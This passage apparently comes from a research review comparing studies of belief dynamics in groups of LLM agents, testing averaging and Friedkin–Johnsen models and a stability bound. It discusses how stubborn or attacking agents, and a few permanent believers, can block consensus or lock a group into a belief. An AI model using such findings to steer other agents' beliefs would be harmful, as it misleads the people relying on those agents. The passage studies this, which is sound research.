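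Dhayalkar goes too far in concluding that a designer's choice of network hardly matters. When all links run both ways and everybody's weights balance, averaging also predicts that the network affects how fast the group reaches its final average but not the average itself. The stronger evidence against averaging is that for some of the models tested, the final belief did not depend on where the group started. The tests also did not place a stubborn agent at the centre of a star network, where Abedini and colleagues found that one attacker did most harm.

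Dhayalkar included stubborn agents who always gave the claim a probability of 0.95. If everyone else moved halfway towards one random neighbour per round, a 10% share of such agents would raise the others' average from 0.5 to about 0.85 within 30 rounds. In the simulations, the stubborn agents moved the average by at most 0.15. Their main effect was to prevent agreement. For Llama, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero.

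Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found that language model agents respond to their peers with a threshold, whereas averaging models assume a steady influence. They told an agent how many of its ten peers accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. As that number increased, the probability that the agent also accepted the forecast stayed low and then rose steeply. A plausible forecast needed three endorsements from experts but more than nine from unreliable sources. A single stubborn neighbour may therefore have almost no effect on such an agent, while several together can change its belief.

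Banerjee and Moghaddas increased the share of permanent believers in groups of 30 until everyone agreed. When they then removed the permanent believers, the other agents kept the belief. Under Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics, those agents would move back towards their initial opinions. Plain averaging would preserve the belief, because averaging identical opinions changes nothing. A steady supply of honest evidence might have broken the consensus, but the agents received none.

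### What a good fit over ten rounds can support

Liu and colleagues prove a bound that shows when a small misfit stays small. If an agent's answer differs from the Friedkin–Johnsen formula by at most δ per round, and no agent gives others a weight of more than λ, then beliefs never stray further from the formula's path than

δ / (1 − λ)

With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.1. With λ = 0.95 it is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. When agents have no attachment to their first opinions, λ is 1 and the gap can keep growing. The formula therefore becomes less reliable as agents listen more to others, and it is least reliable for the open-minded agents whom a stubborn agent can win over.

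The drift that Dhayalkar measured is an error of this kind. A bias of 0.01 per round moves a group by 0.1 in ten rounds and by 0.5 in fifty. The ten-round shift is within the prediction errors of several models in the first table from Abedini and colleagues. In Dhayalkar's comparison, averaging predicted single steps reasonably well, but it also predicted that groups of Qwen2.5-3B agents would move towards a false claim that the real agents rejected.

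None of these five studies gives its agents new evidence after the start, so none tests whether a steady stream of signals can offset a stubborn agent's influence. Ten rounds would also be too few to see the slow losses that the theory predicts. In the earlier example of a large network with bots, the group was still well informed at round ten.
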